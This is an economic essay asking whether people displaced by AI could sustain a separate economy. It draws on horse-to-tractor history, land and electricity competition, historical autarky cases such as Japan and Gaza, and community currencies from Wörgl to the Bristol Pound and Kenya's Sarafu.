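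Smith and many other writers bring up horses when discussing comparative advantage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the most useful account, partly because it starts with the long period in which pessimists about work for horses were wrong. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in 1830 to one in 1833. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them from there. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

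The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%.

The essay explains why tractors replaced horses despite the horses' comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul a ton of freight 5 miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul a ton 50 miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has 3 acres to plough, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to haul a ton another 10 miles. But if the profit on that haulage is less than the cost of keeping the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

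The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, as tractors replaced horses. A working farm horse ate the produce of about three acres, and American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the land that tractors freed to grow food for people and other livestock. Horses became uneconomic even though their feed was getting cheaper, probably because the costs of stables, vets and the farmer's time weren't falling too.

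The replacement of horses by tractors is good evidence that a worker's output can become worth less than the cost of their upkeep. It is poor evidence that machines will take workers' food, because tractors didn't compete with horses for oats. AI could do both at once, since servers need electricity that people also use.

The LessWrong post *why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory of comparative advantage assumes each side can refuse to trade and live on its own. Horses never had that choice because they were owned. People own themselves and, unlike horses, can make most of what they need for each other, so whether they can live on their own depends mostly on whether they have enough land. Feral horses in the American West live on public rangeland without working for anyone, and their main problem is that the government rounds them up when there are too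 many for the grass.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, is more optimistic. He argues that engines beat horses by a similar margin at every task, but AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead at others, so people can specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. And people own the AI, so they will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

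The point about technology is good, and it also applies to a separate economy if its members can get the new tools. The point about specialisation is weaker, because Restrepo's model already includes AI being better at some tasks than others, and wages still stop rising. Owning AI helps people who own none only by giving them rich customers, and their income then comes from the AI economy rather than a separate one.

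### Could AI make land and energy plentiful?

The strongest reason for hope is Restrepo's argument that AI may increase the supply of the things it competes for. But in the land example, bringing the wage back to 0.70 after AI arrives would require either a hundred times as much usable land or technology that makes every worker and acre about four times as productive. Ten times as much land would bring the wage to only 0.35.

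A fourfold gain in productivity is quite plausible, since rich countries have achieved more than that in a century. But it would help people in the main economy more than people in a no-AI zone. If the AI economy gets four times as much out of an acre, it will pay four times as much rent. Ten people using the old methods on ten acres would still produce 10 units, but their land would now rent for 300. Villagers who rent would have to adopt the new methods or leave.

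The energy supply is easier to expand than the supply of land. Korinek and Stiglitz note that humanity uses well under 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, and that machines could eventually collect more in space. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but fast growth would use it up surprisingly soon. At 10% a year, energy use would grow a thousandfold in about 72 years.

AI companies could also build where nobody farms. A data centre needs power, cooling and a network connection, but not good soil or rain, so its owners have little reason to pay extra for good farmland. Deserts would suit solar farms better. The hundred-acre example therefore overstates the threat to ordinary farmland, at least for some decades. Distance gives the villagers less protection from competition for electricity and fuel, because both can be sent to whoever pays most, and the villagers will pay the same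 price even if the nearest data centre is a thousand miles away.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* offers a different reason for hope: chips may run short before energy does. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time. If chips stay scarce, AI owners can't use unlimited power and will leave more of it for everyone else. Smith also thinks governments would probably step in before people starved.

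### Memory chips and electricity in 2026

AI companies are already outbidding other buyers for memory chips, which both phones and data centres need. Multi-year supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese news report on a December forecast by the market research company IDC.

The shortage has hit cheap phones hardest. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Total shipments should fall by about 314 million over the same two years, to 953 million. If these figures are right, cheap phones account for the whole decline, and shipments of phones priced at $200 or more will rise from about 734 million to about 773 million, though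 some of those will be phones that used to cost less than $200.

Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects the average phone price to rise 16.5% in 2027, to $682, after a 28.7% rise in 2026. GeekRadar points out that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no individual phone gets more expensive. Personal computers show the same pattern. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC expects shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027 as the cost of memory pushes affordable machines off the market.

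These forecasts change quickly. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), published in August, gives a larger expected fall for the year than the 14% IDC forecast in December. More importantly, companies can build more memory factories, whereas nobody can make more land, and IDC thinks memory supply could ease in late 2028. The phone market shows how a poor buyer can lose out to AI through ordinary buying and selling, but it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent.

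Electricity is closer to a village's daily needs. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and then to about $329, the maximum allowed. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to existing and expected data centres. Household bills in New Jersey rose roughly 17% to 20% in June 2025, largely because of the 2025–26 auction.

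Data centres weren't the only cause of the price rise. Old plants were closing, new ones were waiting years to connect to the grid, and PJM, the grid operator, had changed how it rates each plant's reliability. Extra demand can make electricity cheaper for households when a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the cost of the wires, but prices jump when demand grows faster than companies can build new supply.

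Sometimes a household can't get power at any price because grid connections are scarce. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housing developers in three west London boroughs that some new homes might have to wait until 2035 for a connection, because data centres had applied first and reserved much of the available capacity. Engineers later found ways to connect many of the homes sooner. When connections are first-come, first-served, even a group with money could have to wait behind data centres.

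### Crofters, commoners and African farmers

History is a better test than phones, because farmers have often lived on land that others could use more profitably. Smith gives two examples of distant buyers leaving less for local people. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, and nearby households sometimes run short. In late nineteenth-century India, growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

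The Highland Clearances resemble the hundred-acre example more closely. From the late eighteenth century, sheep farmers offered landlords in the Scottish Highlands far more rent than the families who kept cattle and grew oats there could pay. The families could still grow what they always had, but most had short leases or none, so the landlords could legally evict them. Some landlords' agents burned the houses to stop people from coming back.

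The tenants' fate then depended on whether the landlords needed workers. Many landlords resettled their tenants on small plots by the sea, where they gathered and burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash used in making glass and soap. The plots were often too small to live on, so the tenants had to keep working. After the kelp trade collapsed in the 1820s, the landlords had little use for the tenants, and some paid for them to emigrate. In 1886, after years of protest, Parliament gave the remaining crofters secure tenure and let a commission set fair rents.

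Enclosure in England affected people who had some claim to the land but often couldn't prove it. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed some 4,000 acts that turned open fields and commons, covering around a fifth of England, into private plots. People with a legal right to use the common usually received a plot in exchange, though a small one might not be worth the cost of fencing. People who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood there only by custom generally got nothing. Losing the grazing was serious, since a cow could be worth as much as half a labourer's yearly wage.

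The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that these enclosure acts led to higher crop yields and more unequal ownership of land. This matches the example, where output rises and people without land lose. But the commoners could look for work on the new farms or in the growing towns, and by the second half of the nineteenth century English wages were rising. People displaced by AI couldn't count on finding other work or on wages eventually rising.

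Both cases involved more than prices. Enclosure needed acts of Parliament, which large landowners dominated. Their power to decide what counted as property harmed the commoners as much as their ability to pay did.

Governments in colonial South Africa set out to weaken African farming, partly to get workers. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many African farmers did well by selling grain to the towns and mines, so they had little reason to take badly paid mining jobs. The governments charged hut taxes in cash, which a family could pay only by selling something or sending someone out to work. The Glen Grey Act of 1894, which the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes introduced as prime minister of the Cape Colony, added a ten-shilling tax on men who didn't leave their district to work for wages. The Natives Land Act of 1913 then barred Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves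 that made up about 7% of the country.

The owners of an AI economy would have no reason to copy that policy of taxing villagers until they looked for jobs, since they wouldn't need the workers. An ordinary property tax might have much the same effect by accident, though. The owners might also still want the land. They would then be in the same position as the Highland landlords after the kelp trade collapsed, who could earn more from sheep and no longer needed the people.

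## How much a small, closed economy can produce

If a group has enough land and fuel, its living standard depends largely on how many people its members can trade with. A few hundred people with good land can feed themselves, but they can't keep a dentist busy or run a glassworks.

### Why small markets make people less productive

Adam Smith explained the main reason in 1776, in the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* titled "That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market". People get much faster at a job when they do nothing else, but they can specialise only if enough customers buy what they make. A nailer in Smith's day could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year. In the remote Highlands of Scotland he couldn't have sold even 1,000 a year, so people there bought nails from a blacksmith who made everything else out of iron too. In his lectures, Smith said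 that a country smith who wasn't used to making nails would struggle to make three or four hundred bad ones in a day, while a boy with practice could easily make 2,000 good ones.

Machinery makes the problem worse because it brings fixed costs, which a producer has to pay however little it sells. Suppose a plant costs $10 million a year to keep open, and each unit it makes costs another $5. If $n$ customers each buy one unit a year, then

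$$\text{cost per unit} = 5 + \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{n}$$

Suppose a plant has fixed costs of $10 million, spends another $5 on each unit, and sells one unit to each customer. A unit then costs $15 with a million customers and $1,005 with 10,000. If nobody will pay more than $40, the plant needs about 286,000 customers, and a smaller group has to use a cruder method or do without. Haircuts, childcare and house repairs need little equipment, so a village can provide them about as well as a city can.

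Fixed costs undermine the assumption of constant returns in Restrepo's proof. In the example used to explain it, 100 workers made 100 units, and any ten of them could leave and make 10. Suppose instead that it takes 20 workers to run the power station and waterworks, and that each of the others makes 1.25 units. A hundred workers still make 100 units. But ten who leave make nothing, because there aren't enough of them to run the power station and waterworks, and thirty who leave make only 12.5 units, or 0.42 each.

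Pay in the AI economy had fallen to 0.7 in that example, so those thirty would earn more by staying. Leaving would raise people's pay only if at least 46 of the hundred went together, whereas under constant returns they could leave in small groups whenever they liked. An employer couldn't profit from setting up a small no-AI zone either, so the possibility of one no longer keeps wages up.

### What isolation has cost whole countries

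Closed economies are so rare that economists have measured the economic losses from isolation in only a few cases. Japan's isolation was the most complete. From 1639 its rulers allowed foreign trade only with the Dutch and the Chinese, under tight limits, and by the mid-1840s exports were about 1.2 cents per person a year. Western powers forced Japan to open to trade in 1859, and by the early 1870s imports per person had grown a hundredfold.

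Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimated how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have had through trade. They took the goods that Japan traded between 1868 and 1875, reduced the quantities to allow for economic growth, and valued them at the prices of the early 1850s. Suppose Japan exported silk worth 10 gold coins at the old prices and imported cloth that would have cost 16. The gain would be at most 6 coins, and less if producing the extra silk took resources away from making other goods.

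By this method, Japan's gain from trade was at most 8% or 9% of GDP. Nearly two-thirds of it came from woollens and muskets. Japan had no sheep, and its weapons had barely improved in two centuries. This suggests that a separate economy would lose most on goods with no good local substitute.

The estimate is limited by the lack of GDP records for Japan in the 1850s, which Bernhofen and Brown had to work around using one region's output in the 1840s and national figures from around 1880. A bigger limitation here is that they deliberately left out gains from larger markets and foreign technology. After two centuries of isolation, the Japanese still spun cotton by hand and made iron in small batches, much as Europeans had in the fifteenth century. J. Richard Huber had earlier estimated that opening to trade brought gains of as much as 65%, but his estimate covered years when foreign machinery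 was arriving. Bernhofen and Brown reject that figure, partly because later research found that the urban wages he relied on had barely risen, but they agree that the long-run effects of trade are probably much larger than the 8% or 9% they measured.

The United States tried isolation for only 14 months. In December 1807, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to stop Britain from seizing them. Import prices rose by about a third, and the prices of exports such as cotton and flour fell by 27%. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) uses these price changes and the volume of trade in 1807 to estimate that the embargo cost about 5% of gross national product, of which exports and shipping had earned about 13% before the ban.

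The embargo also showed which imports Americans could replace. Philadelphia's manufacturers expanded production of carpets, glass, soap and chemicals. But nearly half of imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee and tea, which East Coast producers couldn't easily supply.

Irwin had no good data on how much people switched to other goods, so he made assumptions. He put the cost at 4.2% if imported manufactures were fully replaced and 5.5% if none were. His 2001 working paper had put it at 8%. Some trade also continued, since Congress let ships already abroad bring goods home. In a longer embargo, Americans would have had time to build more factories, but they would also have used up their stocks of foreign goods.

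The blockade of Gaza is the best-documented case, and Gaza, with 1.35 million people, is the closest in size to a plausible separate economy. Israel and Egypt closed the borders in 2007, and Israel substantially eased the restrictions in 2010. *When trade stops* (Etkes and Zimring, 2014) uses surveys of households and firms from 2006 and 2009 to compare Gaza with the West Bank, which had no such blockade. Before the blockade, prices and consumption had moved in much the same way in both places.

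They found that the average household lost the equivalent of 14% to 27% of its earlier spending. Output per worker fell 20% overall, but 37% in manufacturing and less than 1% in services. Factories that might have replaced imports also needed foreign materials, so they shrank along with the exporters. Garment makers bought only 1% of their inputs directly from abroad, but weavers imported 93% of theirs.

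These figures come from a partial blockade, not full isolation. Israel let in food and medical supplies, barely restricted fuel and didn't restrict electricity, and smugglers brought in other goods through tunnels from Egypt. A three-week war also took place in the middle of the blockade, though prices didn't react to it and output soon recovered. PBS reports a UN estimate that Gaza lost up to $16.7 billion over the 11 years to 2018. That is about $1.5 billion a year, slightly more than Gaza's entire annual output when the blockade began, but it includes losses from military operations as well as lost trade.

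### From a country to a village

A village would lose far more than a country by cutting off outside trade. The village buys most of what it uses from elsewhere, while the country would still have millions of people trading with one another inside its borders.

In many standard trade models, the cost of isolation depends on $\lambda$, the share of spending that already goes on home-made goods. With the most pessimistic values that Etkes and Zimring use for Gaza,

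$$\frac{\text{real income in isolation}}{\text{real income with trade}} = \lambda^{0.3}$$

Gaza made about 70% of what it used, excluding energy, for which the formula predicts a 10% loss of income. By the same formula, a village that made 30% of what it used would lose 30% of its income, and one that made 10% would lose half. Nobody has tested the formula on villages, and it seems to underestimate the loss even for Gaza.

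Distance makes a scattered population poorer still. Smith calculated that six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty wagons and four hundred horses. Ten thousand people spread across a large rural area aren't really a single market if delivering a loaf costs more than baking it. Smith also thought that ancient Egypt, India and China had grown rich without encouraging foreign trade, because rivers and canals connected so many people at home. This suggests that a closed economy can do well if it has enough trading links inside it.

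The members of a separate economy might be better off if AI displaced more people. A quarter of Americans, roughly the share with no wealth, would be over 80 million people, far more than the about 31 million who lived in Japan in the 1850s. With public roads and phones, they could support many specialised trades, though they would still need land. If AI displaced only a few per cent of people in each town, those people would have a much harder time finding one another and filling every trade.

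### Machines that wear out

People who formed a separate economy would bring tractors, pumps, computers and medicines with them, so for a while they might live almost as well as before. But they couldn't make new ones. Most medicines expire within a few years. A well-kept tractor can run for decades, though only with spare parts.

Suppose, as in the earlier example about machines, that output per worker depends on the square root of machines per worker. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year and nobody replaces them, output falls by 41% in ten years and 65% in twenty. If careful repair, with parts taken from broken machines, cuts the yearly loss to 3%, output falls by 26% in twenty years. The group could use that time to learn to make ploughs, carts and hand pumps, but it would have much more trouble making antibiotics.

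The Gaza figures may understate the long-run loss because, as Etkes and Zimring note, local firms were still using machinery imported before the blockade. But a longer blockade would also have given firms more time to adapt.

The designer Thomas Thwaites found out how hard replacement can be when, as a student at the Royal College of Art, he tried to build a toaster from raw materials. The cheap model he took apart had 404 parts, according to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*. He limited himself to five materials, iron, copper, plastic, nickel and mica. According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, it still took him nine months and £1,187.54 to copy a toaster that cost £3.99 in the shops. In notes that Dezeen published, he called the result a "half-baked, handmade pastiche".

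The V&A, the London design museum, says Thomas Thwaites's attempt to build a toaster from scratch revealed that nobody could make such a product on a small, local scale. One beginner's attempt is weak evidence for that. A village could melt down scrap instead of mining ore, and its metalworkers would improve with practice. It could also make toast over a fire, without a toaster. But Thwaites relied on manufactured goods that a closed village would eventually lose. He smelted his iron in a microwave oven and built an earlier furnace out of hairdryers.

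A little outside trade would solve much of this. Suppose a thousand people share ten tractors that cost $40,000 each and last twenty years. Replacing them costs $20,000 a year, or $20 per person. One or two members with outside pensions could cover the full $20,000. Medicines and electronics would add to the cost, but AI might make all of these cheaper.

### A separate economy with its own AI

A separate economy could also use AI of its own. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A group with a few old servers could use these models without paying the AI economy for each answer.

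The main benefit of access to an AI model would be specialist knowledge, which a small group lacks. Five thousand people can't keep a radiologist or a soil scientist busy, but a model could answer the few questions a week that they have for each. Somebody else would already have paid the large fixed cost of training it. The model could help a nurse read a scan or a mechanic design a substitute for a part that nobody makes any more. It could also explain how to make penicillin, but the group would still need sterile tanks and purification equipment.

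Old chips may be less of a handicap than they seem. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the group could keep getting better models without buying expensive new chips, for as long as developers released them. These figures are for training, though, and the cost of running models on old hardware may not have fallen as fast. Thompson and colleagues also expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits eventually.

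The group would still have to import chips, along with storage drives and power supplies as the old ones failed. It would probably need solar panels and batteries too. A large AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes, although smaller models can run on a laptop.

If one family owned the only server and charged everyone else to use it, the village bookkeeper could lose her living, just as she might have in the AI economy. Shared ownership would avoid that. If the group also had robots that could do most of its physical work, it would become a small AI economy, and its members would live mostly off what they owned.

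### How many people it takes

No one has worked out how large a closed economy must be to support a given standard of living. The table combines the historical cases with guesses, and the guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| People who can easily trade with one another | What they could probably make | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Food, houses and simple clothes, with most families doing many jobs themselves | Smith's account of the Highlands; the number is a guess |
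| Tens of thousands | The above, plus full-time builders, smiths, teachers and nurses, and repairs to inherited machines | Conjecture |
| About a million | A wide range of services and some manufacturing, using old machines and imported fuel, food and medicine | Gaza, over three years |
| About 30 million | Their own textiles, iron and paper, using old methods | Japan before 1859 |
| Hundreds of millions or more | Advanced chips, modern medicines and aircraft | Conjecture |

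Trade can partly make up for a small population. People in a town of 20,000 that earned enough from outsiders to buy medicines, chips and spare parts would probably live better than people in a completely closed country of a million.

Size alone doesn't make a closed economy rich. Japan had 30 million people in the 1850s and still spun cotton by hand. A separate economy today would start with far more knowledge than Japan had then, and its own AI could help keep that knowledge in use. It would fall behind mainly in technology invented after it separated, and in older technology it could no longer get parts for.

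## How community currencies work and why most stay small

A group with land, tools and enough people still needs a way for its members to pay one another. People shut out of the AI economy would have little official money, meaning the dollars or pounds that a government issues and collects in tax. Poor towns have faced the same shortage, and some responded by making their own money. A community currency is a means of payment issued by a local group or network and accepted mainly within it. Hundreds of groups have tried one since the 1930s, but most of these currencies stayed tiny or disappeared within a few years.

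### Why neighbours with useful skills can fail to trade

Suppose a baker needs her roof mended, a roofer needs a tooth pulled, and a dentist wants bread. Together they could meet all three needs, but no two of them can barter, because in each pair only one person wants what the other offers. They lack what economists call a double coincidence of wants, in which two people each have what the other wants.

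Two people who each need what the other makes are harder to find as people specialise. In a town with 50 trades, where everyone practises one and needs another at random, about 1 person in 50 can supply what a given resident needs. Only about 1 in 2,500 can supply it and also needs what that resident makes.

A single $100 note is enough for a baker, a roofer and a dentist to trade with one another. The baker pays the roofer, the roofer pays the dentist, the dentist buys a month of bread, and the note returns to the baker after $300 of trade. If none of them has $100, or the one who does is afraid to spend it, they don't trade, even though all three can still do the work. A group that sells little to outsiders will keep running short of notes, because it loses some whenever its members buy diesel or medicine from outside.

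### A ledger for three people

The three neighbours could keep a ledger instead of using the note. Under mutual credit, each sale credits the seller and debits the buyer by the same amount, so the balances always sum to zero.

| | Baker | Roofer | Dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roofer mends the baker's roof for 100 | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Dentist treats the roofer for 100 | −100 | 0 | +100 |
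| Baker supplies the dentist with bread for 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baker created the money by going into debt, and it vanished when she delivered the bread. Nobody had to save anything first.

If she left town after the first line, the roofer would hold 100 credits that no one had promised to honour with work. Networks therefore cap how far below zero a member's balance can go. The cap has to be high enough to allow useful trades but low enough to stop a few people from taking a lot from everyone else.

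*The Role of the Third Sector in Paving a 'Third Way'* (Williams, Aldridge and colleagues, 2001) describes how Britain's local exchange trading schemes, or LETS, work. Members list what they offer and want in a directory, agree prices with each other, and pay with cheques in local units. A treasurer records each cheque and sends out statements. The scheme charges no interest, and new members can spend before they earn.

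### Notes, hours and vouchers

Other designs differ mainly in who creates the money and why anyone would take it.

| Design | Who issues it | What limits the issue | Why people accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual credit | Members, whenever one buys on credit | A cap on each member's debt | Other members owe goods or work |
| Printed notes | A local group | The organisers' restraint | Shops have agreed to take them |
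| Notes that lose value if held | A town or local group | The issuer's restraint, or a reserve | As above, sometimes because they pay local taxes |
| Time bank | Members, when one receives help | Usually the coordinator's judgement | An hour given earns an hour of someone else's help |
| Backed vouchers | An organisation that takes in official money | The official money people pay in | Businesses can exchange them for official money |

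Giving people something to buy with a community currency is much harder than printing the notes. Renert argues in *Increase Community Currency Circulation* that the goods and services people trade for a currency determine how much of it organisers can issue. If shops will sell only $5,000 of goods a month for local notes, issuing $50,000 will leave most of the notes unspent or push up prices.

In 1890, according to Fisher's *Stamp Scrip* (1933), the German businessman Silvio Gesell proposed a note that loses value over time. The holder has to buy a stamp at regular intervals to keep the note at face value. At 1% a month, holding 100 for a year costs 12, so people hurry to spend it. That helps when people are hoarding money out of fear, but a shopkeeper who can't find anything to buy with the notes just loses 12 a year.

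A time bank values everyone's hour equally. This suits gardening and lifts to hospital, but a dentist, who trained for years and has to pay for equipment, would earn no more per hour than a dog walker. She might give a few hours out of kindness, but probably wouldn't run a surgery on those terms.

Backed vouchers are the easiest to trust but the least useful to people without money. Someone has to pay a pound to get a one-pound voucher, so the scheme can only steer existing money towards local shops, not increase what members can spend.

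### Where the money leaks out

Leakage, the spending that leaves a local circuit, limits how much trade a given sum can support. Suppose a pensioner spends $100 at the village bakery, and the baker and everyone after her spend 80% of what they receive inside the village. Total sales are

$$100 + 80 + 64 + \dots = \frac{100}{1 - 0.8} = 500$$

When someone spends $100 inside the community, it supports $500 of trade in total if each recipient spends 80% of what they receive inside, but only about $167 if they spend 40%.

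Spending usually leaks out of the local economy through food, rent, fuel and taxes. These take up much of a poor household's budget, and outsiders set the terms of payment. A landlord in another city has a mortgage to pay in official money. Villages don't refine their own diesel, most towns grow little of what they eat, and even a local farmer has to buy fuel and fertiliser. Governments generally require official money for taxes.

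Local notes can't leak out of a community as dollars do, because outsiders won't take them. But local businesses still have bills they must pay in dollars, which limits how many notes they can accept. If a baker spends 60 cents of every dollar of sales on flour, electricity, rent and tax, all payable in dollars, she can accept local notes for at most 40% of her sales.

A community currency can discourage members from buying outside what their neighbours could make. It can't remove the need for inputs that nobody in the group can make. If each dollar of local sales uses up $m$ dollars of outside inputs, and the group receives $E$ dollars from outside, then

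$$\text{total local sales} \le \frac{E}{m}$$

With $1,000 of outside income per person and $m = 0.2$, local sales can't stay above $5,000 per person. A shortage of cash might keep sales well below that limit, and a local currency could help them reach it. With no outside income at all, the only trades that can last are those that need nothing from outside, such as childcare, gardening and repairs with scrap.

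### Wörgl, 1932 to 1933

The most famous community currency, issued by the Austrian town of Wörgl in 1932, lasted about fourteen months. The town had 4,300 inhabitants, about 350 of them unemployed, and owed a savings bank in Innsbruck about 1.3 million schillings. Its mayor, a follower of Gesell, persuaded the town to print "labour certificates" that lost 1% of their value each month unless the holder bought a stamp. The town paid its workers half their wages in certificates, and later three-quarters.

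In *A sustainable miracle*, September (2026) reviews the surviving accounts, which describe about 100,000 schillings of public works in Wörgl, including roads, street lights, a bridge and a ski jump. A government credit covered 12,000 schillings of this, and certificates paid for most of the rest. No more than about 8,000 schillings' worth of certificates circulated at once, so the town must have paid out each one around eleven times. Unemployment fell by 25% in Wörgl while it rose by 19% across Austria.

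Taxes explain much of the speed. Residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in overdue taxes, which they could pay with certificates. Almost all of the first wage payment came back to the treasury within about a day, and the town spent it again. By the mayor's figures, residents cleared about two-thirds of the arrears in roughly a year. September points out that the town would soon have needed another source of demand for the certificates.

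Many people also preferred schillings. Anyone could exchange certificates for them at a 2% fee, and the town's backers had deposited 12,000 schillings to cover these exchanges. One contemporary put the total exchanged at 34,500 schillings over nine months, but two other accounts give fee income of 1,326 schillings, which implies a total of 66,300. A municipal secretary recalled that staff took their certificates straight downstairs to the bank on payday. The records of daily exchanges no longer exist, so nobody can say how much of the activity credited to the certificates was paid for in ordinary schillings. The Innsbruck bank accepted only schillings, and the town's debt to it barely changed.

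In June 1933 the mayor presented the scheme to 170 other Austrian mayors who wanted to copy it. The central bank, which had a legal monopoly on issuing money, banned the certificates. The mayor appealed as far as the Supreme Court in Vienna and lost, and the town withdrew the certificates on 1 September.

A town council in a separate economy could copy the best part of the scheme by accepting local money for its taxes. American experience in the 1930s also suggests this works, since local scrip that people could use for taxes generally did better than scrip they couldn't. But a council that owes money to outsiders, or has to buy asphalt from them, can accept only a limited amount of local money.

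### Small schemes in Britain and America

*LETS get real* (Aldridge and Patterson, 2002) reports that the number of LETS in Britain grew from five in 1992 to an estimated 450 in 1998. When Williams and colleagues tried to survey every scheme in 1999, they found only 303. The 113 that replied had an average of 71.5 members and a turnover equivalent to £4,664, or about £65 per member. Scaled up to the whole country, these averages gave totals of 21,816 members and £1.4 million in turnover. The true totals may have been lower, since barely functioning schemes are less likely to answer a questionnaire.

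The members were the sort of people a separate economy would include. About 62% weren't employed, and two-thirds lived in households with incomes below £20,000. Nearly two-thirds of those registered as unemployed said LETS had helped them cope, but it supplied only 3.1% of their income. Members valued it more for the people they met, and 76% said it had given them a network they could call on for help.

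American groups mostly printed notes, and few of these currencies lasted. Collom (2005), in *Community Currency in the United States*, identified 82 attempts since 1991, of which only 17 (20.7%) were still active. The currencies tended to appear in cities with more poverty, unemployment and self-employment, which fits the idea that people try local money when they are short of official money. *An Economic Analysis Of Contemporary Local Currencies In The United States* concludes that printed local money didn't promote local development during the stable 1990s, but might bring wider benefits in a crisis.

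The Bristol Pound, which ran from 2012 to 2021, had advantages that most local currencies lack. It offered phone payments from the start, and the city council accepted it for local taxes. For a time, members could also pay their energy bills with it, according to Great Western Credit Union's *Platform change for Bristol Pound*. The council paid the architects who refurbished City Hall in Bristol Pounds, so it spent more of them than it received in local taxes. By 2017, members had spent five million Bristol Pounds, according to ITV News' *Bristol Pound* (2021).

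Very few people used the Bristol Pound regularly. *The Rise and Fall of the Bristol Pound* (Petz and Finch, 2025) reports that individual membership peaked at about 1,300 in an area of some 650,000 people, and that only about a tenth of members used the currency in a typical month. Finch, who ran the organisation in its later years, had been hired to work out what was going wrong. Businesses had joined hoping for new customers, but mostly found existing customers paying in a more awkward way. They also had to train staff, reconcile two kinds of takings and find suppliers who would accept the currency.

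As important firms left, the trading network broke up. The ratio of spending to balances fell from 1.79 in 2016–17 to 1.59 in 2019–20, although the scheme was meant to make money change hands more often. Apple Pay had also made the scheme's text-message payments look slow, and a new city administration was less supportive.

Running the Bristol Pound was expensive. Staff spent about 22 hours a week delivering notes and checking them against the sterling reserve, and each new series of notes cost over £10,000 to produce. The organisation received more than £1.2 million in grants over eight years, though much of this was for side projects, including an unsuccessful mutual credit scheme. The currency's planned successor, Bristol Pay, closed in mid-2023 after three years of trying to raise money, according to the organisers' Bristol Pound website. Petz and Finch wrote in 2025 that the Lewes Pound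 was the last of Britain's similar "town pounds" in use.

The Bristol Pound is a poor test of what people without money could do, because its users were well off. In a 2014 survey, 82% of them were graduates. Some businesses paid staff partly in Bristol Pounds, but nobody received state benefits in them. A poor resident without such an employer could get them only by exchanging sterling or selling something to someone who had them.

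### Business networks in Switzerland and Sardinia

WIR has lasted far longer than any of these. Zurich business owners founded it in 1934 as a credit network among firms. What is now the WIR Bank runs the network and issues its credits. *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits* (Stodder and Lietaer, 2016) describes the credits as having no backing in Swiss francs. The network's founders took ideas from Gesell, but the bank formally gave up his doctrine in 1952. By 2009 it had 68,000 member businesses and a turnover equivalent to 1.6 billion francs, or about 23,500 francs per member. September reports that WIR was still circulating in 2026.

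That is large for a community currency but small for Switzerland, whose GDP in 2009 was roughly 600 billion francs. Firms use WIR mainly as a supplement to francs. *Complementary credit networks and macroeconomic stability* (Stodder, 2009) found that WIR use rises when the economy slows, because firms short of cash turn to WIR credit. Stodder and Lietaer found that larger firms then build up bigger WIR balances, while smaller firms spend theirs faster. Small businesses go back to francs when conditions improve, according to *Currency Pluralism and Economic Stability* (Kalinowski, 2011).

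Firms with two kinds of income can make this work. Suppose a printer's press stands idle on Fridays, and a customer wants a job priced at 1,000 that requires 300 francs' worth of paper and ink. If the customer pays 300 in francs and 700 in WIR, the printer covers those costs and has 700 WIR to spend with another member, say on repairs to his van. He could even take the whole 1,000 in WIR if his other customers bring in enough francs for the paper and ink. If none of his customers had francs, he would eventually be unable to buy these supplies.

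Sardex, a digital network among businesses in Sardinia, follows a similar model. Transaction records show that short loops of trade, like the one between the baker, the roofer and the dentist, became more common over two years. But a company that runs a local currency still needs official money for its own bills, and the one behind Sardex got into financial trouble. In 2026 it reached a settlement with its creditors that reorganised its financial, commercial and tax debts and included a recovery plan, according to *Sardex relaunches the fintech challenge* (2026), a statement from Crowe, which advised the company.

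### Sarafu in Kenya

The best evidence on poor people using local money with one another comes from Sarafu, a Kenyan digital currency for basic mobile phones. Grassroots Economics, a Kenyan non-profit, ran it in 2020 and 2021, with one unit worth roughly one shilling. Mattsson, Criscione and Ruddick published almost 17 months of its transaction records in *Sarafu Community Inclusion Currency 2020–2021* (2022). Registered accounts rose from 8,354 to about 55,000, and users made about $2.8 million of payments.

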